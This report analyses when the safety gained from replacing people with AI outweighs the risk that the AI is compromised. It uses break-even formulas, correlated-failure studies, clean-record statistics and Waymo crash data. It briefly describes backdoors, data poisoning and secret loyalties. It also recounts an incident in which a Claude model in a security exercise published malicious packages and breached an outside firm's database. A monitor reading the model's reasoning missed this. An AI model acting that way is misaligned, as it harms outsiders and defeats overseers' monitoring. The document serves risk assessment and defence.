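# When the risk of compromise outweighs the safety gained from reliable AI

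## Why AI is trusted to act more predictably than people, and what a compromise is

Organisations increasingly give AI systems work that people used to do in driving, policing, banking and running industrial plant, often for the sake of safety. People get tired, frightened and angry, some take bribes, and some treat one person worse than another for no good reason. A machine has no moods or financial interests, and it can do the same thing at any hour. This uniformity is also a danger, because when thousands of units have identical software, a person who gains control of that software can misuse all of them at once. Weighing an everyday gain in safety against a rare but very large loss requires quite different evidence for each.

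The case for trusting AI over people starts with the deaths linked to drunkenness and tiredness, which don't affect computers. In the United States, 11,904 people died in 2024 in crashes that involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal road-safety regulator. They made up 30 percent of the year's 39,254 road deaths. GHSA's *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), from the association of state highway safety offices, puts the deaths involving a drowsy driver at 6,326 in 2023. NHTSA warns that an impaired driver's involvement does not prove that alcohol caused the crash, and GHSA reached its number by applying a share from 2017–2021 to the 2023 total. A driver can also be both drunk and drowsy, so the two figures cannot simply be added. Even after a generous discount, alcohol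 or drowsiness still played some part in thousands of deaths a year.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgment, as when two officials decide the same file differently. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can also reduce bias, because they rely on statistical predictors where people take mental shortcuts. He concedes that an algorithm can reproduce discrimination in its data. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) adds cases in which a comparison with algorithms exposed human errors. Judges deciding on bail gave too much weight to the current offence and to the defendant's mugshot, and doctors deciding whom to test for heart attacks gave too much weight to current symptoms. Sunstein said in an interview that if lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, "the moral case for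 using the algorithm starts to look really strong."

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. In a given task, people cause a certain amount of harm each year through fatigue, fear, bias and corruption.
2. An AI system has none of these weaknesses, and in tests it does the same task with less harm.
3. The system that goes into service will act as the system in the tests did.
4. So putting the system in people's place prevents the difference in harm, year after year.

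The harm avoided each year is the routine gain. Advocates rarely state step 3, presumably because it seems too obvious to mention.

Step 2 needs a qualification. Sunstein's claim about noise is true of a fixed scoring formula, which always gives the same file the same score. It is much less true of the AI agents now entering service, which are systems built on language models that plan and act using software tools. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) grants that mood, hunger and lack of sleep do not affect such agents, but points out that the underlying language models give inconsistent results even in similar situations.

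Step 3 can fail in several ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a claim of reliability to include a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, which counts only for the exact configuration tested. If the model, the prompt or a connected tool changes, the affected parts need testing again, which is demanding for software that its maker updates every few weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be. Somebody may also have taken control of the system between testing and use.

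### Reliability, predictability and security

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under normal conditions. Predictability is how accurately an observer can tell in advance what it will do in a given situation. Security is separate from both and concerns what happens when someone is trying to make the system fail.

An automatic barrier at a railway crossing is reliable if it comes down for 9,999 trains out of 10,000. If it fails only when snow covers the sensor, it is also predictable, and the railway can post a guard when it snows. A barrier that never came down would be perfectly predictable, but it would kill people. Even if the railway knew exactly how reliable and predictable its barrier was, an attacker could still get in if the maintenance firm's remote login had kept its factory password.

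*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the distinction. It measures consistency by running an agent several times on the same task and calculating (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The paper uses "predictability" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

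The study covers natural variation and incidental faults, and deliberately excludes adversarial attacks. That is a sensible way to do the research, but a buyer can't infer from a high reliability score that the system is hard to attack.

### What counts as a compromise

A compromise occurs when someone gains the power to direct or corrupt a system against its rightful purpose. There are five main routes:

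- An intruder breaks into the computers or networks that run the system, as with any other software.
- Someone plants material in the data from which a model learns, so that the trained model behaves as the planter wishes (data poisoning).
- Someone doctors what the system sees or reads while it is working, for instance by sticking tape on a stop sign so that a car's vision software takes it for something else.
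- An insider at a supplier slips malicious code into a model or an update before the customer receives it.
- A superior with lawful access orders the system to do what the law forbids.

Planted training data can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. It can also give the model a secret loyalty, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes as covertly advancing one party's interests while appearing to operate normally.

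*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, provides official terms for most of these routes. It covers attacks on training data, inputs and supplied components, and leaves ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. It uses the term "integrity violation" for an attack that forces a system to work against its intended objectives and towards the attacker's own.

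A taxonomy of this kind starts from an attacker, but it should also include a minister or police chief who gives orders through the proper channel, because those orders can have the same effect as an attack. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that governments are accountable partly because officials and soldiers can refuse an order or drag their feet, and that an AI system loyally serving the leader of a coup would be catastrophic even if it worked exactly as designed. Including lawful superiors makes the definition harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what the rightful purpose is. The answer must come from a law or a charter, since the chain of command is itself in doubt.

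Nobody directs an ordinary fault. When Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, a case that Pan and colleagues cite, nobody had planned the mistake or could have chosen whom it affected.

A model that does serious damage unprompted is harder to classify. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined four such incidents in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each happened during a security exercise in which a Claude model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and it broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

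The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Over a long run, the model registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three of the incidents and judged them closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers reran the model from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to its behaviour, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the incidents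 to biased reasoning, which discounted inconvenient evidence, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

This was not a compromise by the definition above. No outsider steered the models, and Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. The distinction may matter little to the firm whose database was breached, but it matters for the risk assessment, because researchers can rerun the situation to estimate how often a model will behave this way, and they can't get a comparable rate for a hostile person. In one simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that simulations may not carry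 over to the real world, but they still let researchers measure the tendency and train against it.

The incidents are strong evidence against step 3 of the argument. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it read the model's reasoning and concluded from it that nothing real was at stake. When the monitor could not see that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. If testing can miss a tendency that nobody was trying to hide, it is likely to do worse against something an adversary has hidden carefully.

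### Why compromise does not behave like ordinary error

A system that fails once in a million operations and performs a hundred million a year will have about a hundred ordinary failures a year, in different places and on different days, and the emergency services can deal with each as it comes. An adversary who controls the system can cause all hundred failures in one minute, during a storm or an evacuation. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 Harvard report now mainly of historical interest, already described backdoors that attackers could use "at a time and place of their choosing". Average failure rates are little help in judging this risk. Even without considering adversaries, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does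 catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent.

The scale of the harm depends on how many units one weakness affects. Suppose that ten guards each have a 1 percent chance of taking a bribe on a given night, and that they decide independently. The chance that all ten take one is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If ten copies of one model replace them, and that model has a 1 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that all ten are open to attack is 1 percent. Real guards socialize and answer to the same boss, so the true figure for people is far higher than this calculation suggests, but copies of one model are an extreme case. Shared failure means that many units fail together because they have the same software, model, supplier or update. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that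 multiplying their separate reliabilities gave a meaningless answer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about the economy, that one agent's mistakes, when copied within and between firms, do not cancel out in the aggregate.

Buying from a second supplier reduces the risk less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. The study measured ordinary mistakes, not attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about security. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that inputs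 crafted to fool one model also fool others to the extent that the models share structure, which gives an attacker a uniform and predictable target. Few organisations can afford to build the leading models, so, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes, many agents are likely to inherit the same security weaknesses.

The predictability that makes people trust an AI system also helps attackers. Someone with a copy of the system can test attacks in private until one works, and can then expect it to work on every other copy. Someone trying to bribe officials can't practice this way, and even if the first official accepts, the second may report him. Identical copies also help defenders, because one patch can fix them all overnight, but only if the defenders find the flaw first.

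A good safety record gives almost no warning of a backdoor. Ten years of safe operation are excellent evidence about ordinary errors, because those would have shown up. But a backdoor can stay inactive until it receives its signal, so a clean record is about as likely with one as without, and barely changes the probability that one exists. Records of failed attacks are better evidence, but only about attackers of the same skill. Mathematical proofs can't currently provide the missing assurance either. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind that support parts of modern cryptography, and that many defences are used because they appear to work.

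### The people being replaced

Human institutions are also compromised fairly often. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports its members' estimate that organisations lose 5 percent of revenue to fraud each year. That figure is based on professional judgement. The case figures, as summarised by Professional Security, are firmer. A typical scheme ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $104,000, but a minority of very large cases pulled the average up to $1,457,000. Owners and executives committed 16 percent of the frauds.

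*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that checks and balances fail when enough people coordinate or share a blind spot, but that oversight makes it harder for one person to fail unnoticed and for a group to coordinate a failure. Most fleets of identical machines have much less protection than this.

The people an AI system replaces could also have been captured, so the routine gain should be weighed against the difference between the AI system's risk of capture and theirs. Corruption can easily be counted twice in this calculation. If the routine gain already includes the petty bribes that an automated inspector will never take, they should not be subtracted again from the risk of compromise. That leaves rare, large captures, such as a bought ministry on one side and a bought model on the other. The break-even probability is the yearly chance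 of compromise at which the expected loss equals the routine gain, and it has to be worked out from these large captures.

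## How to weigh a steady gain against a rare, large loss

The break-even probability comes from adding up the harm to expect in a year under each arrangement. If people do the task, they cause some routine harm, RP, through mistakes and petty misconduct. There is also a chance, pH, that someone captures them on a large scale, causing a loss LH. If an AI system does the task, the matching terms are RA, pA and LA. The AI system is the better choice in expectation when

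RP + pH·LH > RA + pA·LA

The difference RP − RA is the routine gain, B, so the condition becomes

B + pH·LH > pA·LA

Dividing by LA gives the yearly chance of compromise below which the AI system comes out ahead:

break-even probability = (B + pH·LH) / LA

In an invented example, a country has 400 hospitals where nurses and pharmacists set the doses on infusion pumps. An AI system that took over the job would prevent 40 deaths a year from dosing mistakes. It would also prevent a rarer harm from corrupt staff: about one year in fifty, a ring of bribed pharmacists passes diluted drugs and 100 patients die, an average of two deaths a year. But someone who gained control of the AI system could raise the doses in every hospital on the same night. The staff would stop the pumps after about 15 deaths in each hospital, or 6,000 altogether. The break-even probability of such a compromise is (40 +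 2)/6,000, or 0.7 percent a year, so the hospitals should switch if they expect one less often than about once in 143 years.

The break-even probability depends heavily on the inputs. If the staff stopped the pumps after half as many deaths, it would double to 1.4 percent. In a country where bribed rings formed one year in ten and killed 1,000 people each time, it would be 2.3 percent, because the people there are themselves a serious risk. A fuller calculation would also replace pA·LA with a sum of such terms, one for each kind of compromise, because breaking into one hospital's pumps is easier but much less deadly than breaking into the supplier's update server.

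A system exactly at break-even will usually look like a success. If the risk of compromise is 0.7 percent a year, the chance of 20 years without one is 0.993 to the twentieth power, or 87 percent. In that case the hospitals will have prevented 800 deaths from dosing mistakes, and anyone who warned about attackers will look foolish. In the other 13 percent of cases, a compromise will cause as many deaths in one night as the system would prevent in more than a century.

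### Fleet size and second suppliers

People often assume that a bigger fleet of identical machines must be a worse bet. In expectation it need not be. Suppose that each of N units brings a routine gain b, avoids an expected loss h from captured people, and causes a loss m if the system is compromised. The break-even probability is then

(bN + hN) / mN = (b + h) / m

and N drops out. A system in 40 hospitals has the same break-even probability as one in 400. The larger fleet can suffer a larger disaster, but it also saves more lives in the meantime, in the same proportion.

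The obvious precaution is to divide the fleet among several suppliers. If k suppliers each run N/k units, and each independently has a chance p of being compromised, the expected loss is k × p × m(N/k) = pmN, the same as with one supplier. The chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k, or nearly kp when p is small, but the loss from any one compromise falls from mN to mN/k. The table below shows the results for the 400 hospitals, with p at 1 percent. In the last row, a tenth of each supplier's risk is assumed to come from a flaw common to all four.

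| Arrangement | Expected deaths a year | Chance of some compromise in a year | Deaths if one supplier is compromised | Chance of losing all 400 hospitals in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 60 | 1% | 6,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Four independent suppliers | 60 | 3.9% | 1,500 | 1 in 100 million |
| Four suppliers with a shared flaw | 60 | 3.7% | 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

Splitting the fleet therefore buys smaller disasters at the price of more frequent ones. It lowers the expected loss only if harm grows faster than the number of units hit. Suppose that compromising n units causes harm c·n^a, where c and a are constants. Ignoring the small chance of two compromises in one year, the expected loss with k suppliers is

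k · p · c(N/k)^a = p · c · N^a · k^(1−a)

If a is 1, k cancels out, so splitting doesn't change the expected loss. If a is 2, using four suppliers cuts the expected loss to a quarter. If a is below 1, splitting increases the expected loss. Patient records are a good example of this last case. If all four suppliers hold the same records, a thief can get every record by breaking into any one supplier.

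Road traffic shows both effects. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated an attack that stops a random selection of cars. A road closes abruptly once stopped cars happen to line up across all its lanes. With six stopped cars per kilometre of lane, a two-lane road has about a 60 percent chance of being blocked. When they applied their formula to Manhattan's street map, they found that up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane cut off only small pockets of the city. At about 13, the network breaks into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations drops sharply. Above 20, almost every road is blocked.

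If one company had 16 cars per kilometre of lane, an attack on it would break up the city, but an attack on any one of four companies with 4 each would not. At 40 cars per kilometre, two companies would have 20 each, and an attack on either could bring Manhattan to a halt. Splitting the fleet in two would then double the chance of gridlock and hardly reduce its extent. Vivek and colleagues recommend dividing networks into compartments, and by their numbers each compartment has to be small enough to stay below the threshold.

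### Suppliers and safeguards that fail together

The third row of the table is probably nearer the truth than the second. With one-tenth of the risk in common, the chance of losing every hospital at once is 100,000 times what the calculation gives if the risks are independent. Kim and colleagues, who found that models tend to make the same mistakes, also report that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated connection, so a buyer who picked them for variety would have had no warning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Neither study involved an attacker, but their results mean that a claim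 of independence between suppliers needs evidence.

Decades ago, software engineers hoped to get very reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe the best-known test of the idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs. They found far more simultaneous failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this happens even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes another's failure there more likely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling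 software design diversity*, still find clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version. But the gain is much smaller than multiplying the versions' failure rates together would suggest.

Testing also will not show soon enough whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true rate of joint failure is once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times as high. A laboratory could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

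The same arithmetic applies to several safeguards placed around one AI system. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail at once in one of 10 billion cases. If they always fail on the same occasions, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard. Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, checking each against seven conditions that might defeat it. The three that are easiest to adopt, which all adjust an already trained model using judgments from people or other models, share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalized wrongly to new situations. The comparison rests more on reasoning than on experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory,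 but anyone who multiplies failure rates together in a safety case has to address it.

Whether safeguards tend to fail together also affects which one to add next. Suppose the first fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first has also failed, brings the joint failure rate down to 5 percent. Adding a less reliable one that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the first, brings it down to 2 percent. For the hospitals, a nurse who glances at the pump every hour may reduce the risk more than another piece of software that reads the same data as the first.

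### What a clean record proves

If a system has a yearly chance p of compromise, its chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So n clean years rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly risk above about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent takes some 300 clean system-years, and showing that it is below the hospitals' 0.7 percent takes about 430. Ten clean years rule out only risks above 26 percent. (The rule itself gives 30, as it runs a little high for small n.)

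For ordinary faults, each pump is a separate trial, so 400 hospitals gather evidence 400 times as fast as one. But all the hospitals together count as a single trial for a compromise of the software they share. If they run the same model for a year without incident, they have collected one system-year of evidence and need 429 more.

The history of self-driving cars shows the difference. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95 percent confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles, which matches the 3/n rule. A test fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving around the clock. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent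 would take 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) disagreed, calculating from real-world crash data that a few million miles would typically be enough, although Sweden's roads are so safe that 1.9 billion would be needed there.

A large fleet can largely settle disputes about how often autonomous cars crash. If 2,500 commercial cars were each driven as much as those in RAND's hypothetical fleet, they would cover 275 million miles in six months. But if they all ran the same software, they would count as one system, and those six months would provide only half a system-year of evidence about compromise. Kalra and Paddock listed crashes caused by cyberattack among the new risks of autonomous vehicles, but no amount of mileage could have measured that risk.

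An observer may judge a system by prior beliefs as well as by its record, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much the record can add to those beliefs. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for a time t without failing should give even odds that it will last for another t, so five years without failure justify only even odds of five more. If the observer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand, he must in effect have believed in the million before testing started. That belief has to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or the developer's history, which supports less than one might hope. If a supplier's last eight systems all met the standard, the same kind of reasoning gives the ninth a 90 percent chance of meeting it too, assuming it is similar to the others.

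Testing takes far too long to measure the rates of the rarest failures. Some safety-critical equipment in airliners must have less than one chance in a billion of failing in any hour, but the certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no such number for software errors, because no available method could confirm it. Butler and Finelli considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure. Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve this problem, because the common bugs turn up first. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

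In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years and stood by this conclusion, but reported some progress. Fast computers can now simulate enormous amounts of operation, so the doubt is now about the quality of the simulator rather than the length of the test. They also complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The possibility of compromise tightens that limit, because a simulator can reproduce a million nights of normal dosing but not the attacks that hostile governments and disgruntled employees have yet to think of.

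British nuclear regulators dealt sensibly with such limits. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that the regulators' guidelines told plant designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Designers who needed more safety had to add a separate protection system. Regulators could do the same for compromise by setting a minimum pA that applicants may claim. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would stop companies from presenting a decade without a compromise as proof that the risk is one in a million.

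### Attackers who choose their moment

The 3/n rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Random faults in electronic parts fit these assumptions closely enough, as do bugs in unchanged software. Attacks by an intelligent adversary do not, and 300 clean system-years may show only that nobody had yet wanted to attack. Observing 300 systems for one peaceful year would produce such a record, but it could not be used to estimate the risk in the first year of a war.

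Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give several examples of what goes wrong when analysts assess the risk of attacks as they would the risk of earthquakes. An attacker may wait for a day when his chance of success exceeds some level he has set. A more patient attacker waits longer and is more likely to succeed when he strikes, so the danger can be growing even as the period without attacks gets longer. Publishing a risk assessment can also make it wrong, because an attacker who reads it may avoid whatever it ranks as most likely, expecting the defenders to have prepared for it.

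Keeping the assessment secret solves only part of the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. In a standard analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against it. Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 576,000, so light protection is the better choice. Someone who has a copy of an AI model and can rehearse attacks on it in private is in the same position as this attacker.

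Records of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invent an example in which elite attackers mostly chose attack A and ordinary attackers mostly chose attack B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A. But because elite attackers succeeded more often, A's overall success rate was 46 percent and B's only 11 percent. A defender who saw only the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push both groups towards B, the more effective attack for each.

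These criticisms also apply to the break-even formula. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects to a formula that American agencies used to rank terrorist targets, partly because it multiplies its terms as though they were unrelated. The product pA·LA has the same fault. Attackers prefer big targets, so pA tends to rise with LA, and fleet size matters after all. If a fleet doubles and the bigger prize raises the yearly chance of compromise by half, the routine gain doubles while the expected loss triples.

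An estimated probability of attack is a poor basis for choosing among actions, because attackers change their plans in response to what defenders do, and the estimate then shifts. A probability of flood doesn't have this problem, since building a wall doesn't redirect the flood toward a weaker target by design. Barry Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, held that the two probabilities are the same in kind because both express what the analyst knows. That is defensible as a claim about what probability means, but it doesn't solve the practical problem.

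The formula survives as a threshold. Nobody has to estimate pA exactly to ask whether it could plausibly exceed 0.7 percent. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the course of action whose expected loss is smallest under the worst probabilities that the attacker might plausibly be working with. Suppose that security experts can only say that pA lies somewhere between 0.1 and 5 percent a year. The expected loss is then anywhere from 6 to 300 deaths a year, against a gain of 42, and arguing about the middle of the range will not get the hospitals far. They can instead put the worst case into the formula and solve for the loss:

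LA = (B + pH·LH) / pA = 42 / 0.05 = 840 deaths

If the hospitals can limit the worst compromise to 840 deaths, or about two per hospital instead of 15, the system is worth having even at the pessimistic end of the estimates. Engineers can test whether they have met this target. A mechanical stop that prevents a pump from exceeding a safe rate works equally well against amateurs and intelligence services. Sending updates to 20 hospitals at a time is a weaker protection, because it helps only if a malicious update does its damage at once, and a backdoor would stay inactive until all 400 hospitals had installed it.

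### Can an invented catastrophe defeat any technology?

Anyone who can choose LA freely can make it large enough to reject anything. If a critic says that compromised pumps might somehow set off a chain of events that kills eight billion people, the break-even probability falls to about one in 190 million a year, and no test could show that the risk is lower than that.

Such a chain can dominate the comparison even after its harm is multiplied by its very low probability. If the chain has five steps with a one-in-ten chance each, one compromise in 100,000 leads to the catastrophe, and one hundred-thousandth of eight billion is still 80,000 expected deaths. The made-up chain outweighs the 6,000 deaths that someone worked out, and the result depends entirely on whether the critic guessed one in ten or one in a hundred for each step.

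A better rule is to include a step in the calculation only if there is evidence for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this standard to the largest losses. It requires separate arguments for the initial failure, its spread, the failure of the barriers and the loss of any way to recover, because evidence for one step does not establish the others. The figure of 6,000 meets the standard in principle, since it depends on how many hospitals are connected, how fast a pump can run and how soon a nurse would notice, all of which an inspector can check. A critic who proposes a larger figure has to identify the further connections that would produce it.

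This rule will sometimes leave out a real danger that nobody has yet found evidence of. It also works better for systems such as infusion pumps, which have narrow authority and a physical limit on the harm they can do. An AI agent with broad access to networks and money has no such limit, so a critic who invents a catastrophe can at least fairly ask its owner to say where the agent's authority ends. The rule must apply to people too, so a critic who imagines the worst that a hijacked AI system could do should also imagine the worst that a bribed minister could do.

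### Does expected value take catastrophe too lightly?

Other critics complain that expected value treats 6,000 deaths in one night as equal to 42 deaths a year for 143 years, when most people would find the single night far worse. Existing safety limits don't reflect this difference either. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who report that regulators in several developed countries treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million or 1 in 2 million as acceptable. If the pumps serve 20 million patients, 42 expected deaths a year give each patient a yearly risk of about 1 in 476,000, which falls in the tolerable range between those limits. That risk is the same whether the deaths come steadily or all at once.

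Part of the public's aversion reflects real harm that the death toll omits. After such a night, patients would avoid hospitals and some would die at home, and those deaths should be counted in LA. The rest of the aversion is a preference about how deaths are distributed over time, which a government can include by multiplying very large losses by a weight. A weight of 10 lowers the hospitals' break-even probability from 0.7 to 0.07 percent.

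The weight should be public, because applying it can lead to more deaths. Suppose that pA is really 0.2 percent. The system would then prevent 42 deaths a year and cause 12 on average, but a government that applied the weight would reject it, and 30 more people would die each year on average. Voters will disagree about whether that is right, and calculation can't settle the question. Some will accept the extra deaths to avoid any chance of the system causing 6,000 at once. Others will say that a death counts the same whether or not it makes the news.

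It also matters who dies. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists the transfer of risk among what net failure rates miss. If the new pumps protected frail patients on several drugs but put healthy women in labour at risk, total deaths could fall, yet those women would have good reason to object.

Irreversible losses need different treatment, because averaging good years against bad ones makes sense only if more years follow for the gains to accumulate. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between disasters that a society can recover from, however terrible, and those that permanently remove its ability to recover. Almost no system in ordinary use could cause the second kind by itself. For one that could, it is better to cap the probability of disaster than to weigh it against the gains, because no number of prevented dosing errors would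 make up for the loss.

Smaller irreversible changes are much more common and easier to overlook. The morning after the attack, the hospitals could go back to setting doses by hand if the nurses still knew how. After 15 years of automation, many wouldn't, and patients would keep dying for weeks while the nurses learned. The loss from a compromise can therefore grow every year even if the software doesn't change. Regular practice without the AI system would limit that loss but sacrifice some of the routine gain.

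### The evidence each side owes

Whoever proposes to replace people with an AI system has the best access to its design and should supply:

- a measurement of routine harm by people and by the AI system in the same conditions, using the same definition of harm and counting any new kinds of mistake that the system introduces;
- an estimate of how often people in that job are captured on a large scale, and with what loss, leaving out the petty corruption already counted in the routine gain;
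- the length of the clean record in system-years, with units that share software counted as one;
- an upper limit on the loss from a compromise, resting on physical or legal limits to the system's authority that an outsider can inspect;
- reasons to think that the suppliers or safeguards fail on different occasions, if the case depends on having several;
- a demonstration that the system is still worth having at the highest chance of compromise that independent security experts consider plausible.

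Whoever opposes the replacement owes less about the system's internals, which they usually can't see, but should still supply:

- a specific way of gaining control of the system, and someone with a reason to use it;
- evidence for each step from gaining control to the claimed loss, including why the staff or the other safeguards would not stop it;
- a comparison with what the same attacker could do by bribing, threatening or giving orders to the people who do the job now;
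- the weight they place on mass harm, if their case needs one, and the number of routine deaths they are prepared to accept for it.

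## Driverless taxi fleets

Driverless taxis provide real data for a calculation that this report has so far illustrated with hypothetical hospitals. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities without a driver. It publishes its mileage and crash data, so the safety gained from its routine operation is better measured than that of almost any other AI system. The likelihood of a compromise and the harm it would cause are still largely guesswork.

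### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 95% | 55 |
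| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers divided police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate by the estimated miles people drive there. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones, they weighted each district by how much Waymo drives in it. They also raised the human rate of injury crashes, since NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of these are never reported to police. They did not adjust the rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so any unreported ones make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

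The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would wrongly look twice as dangerous if researchers compared it with the rate of one in 200.

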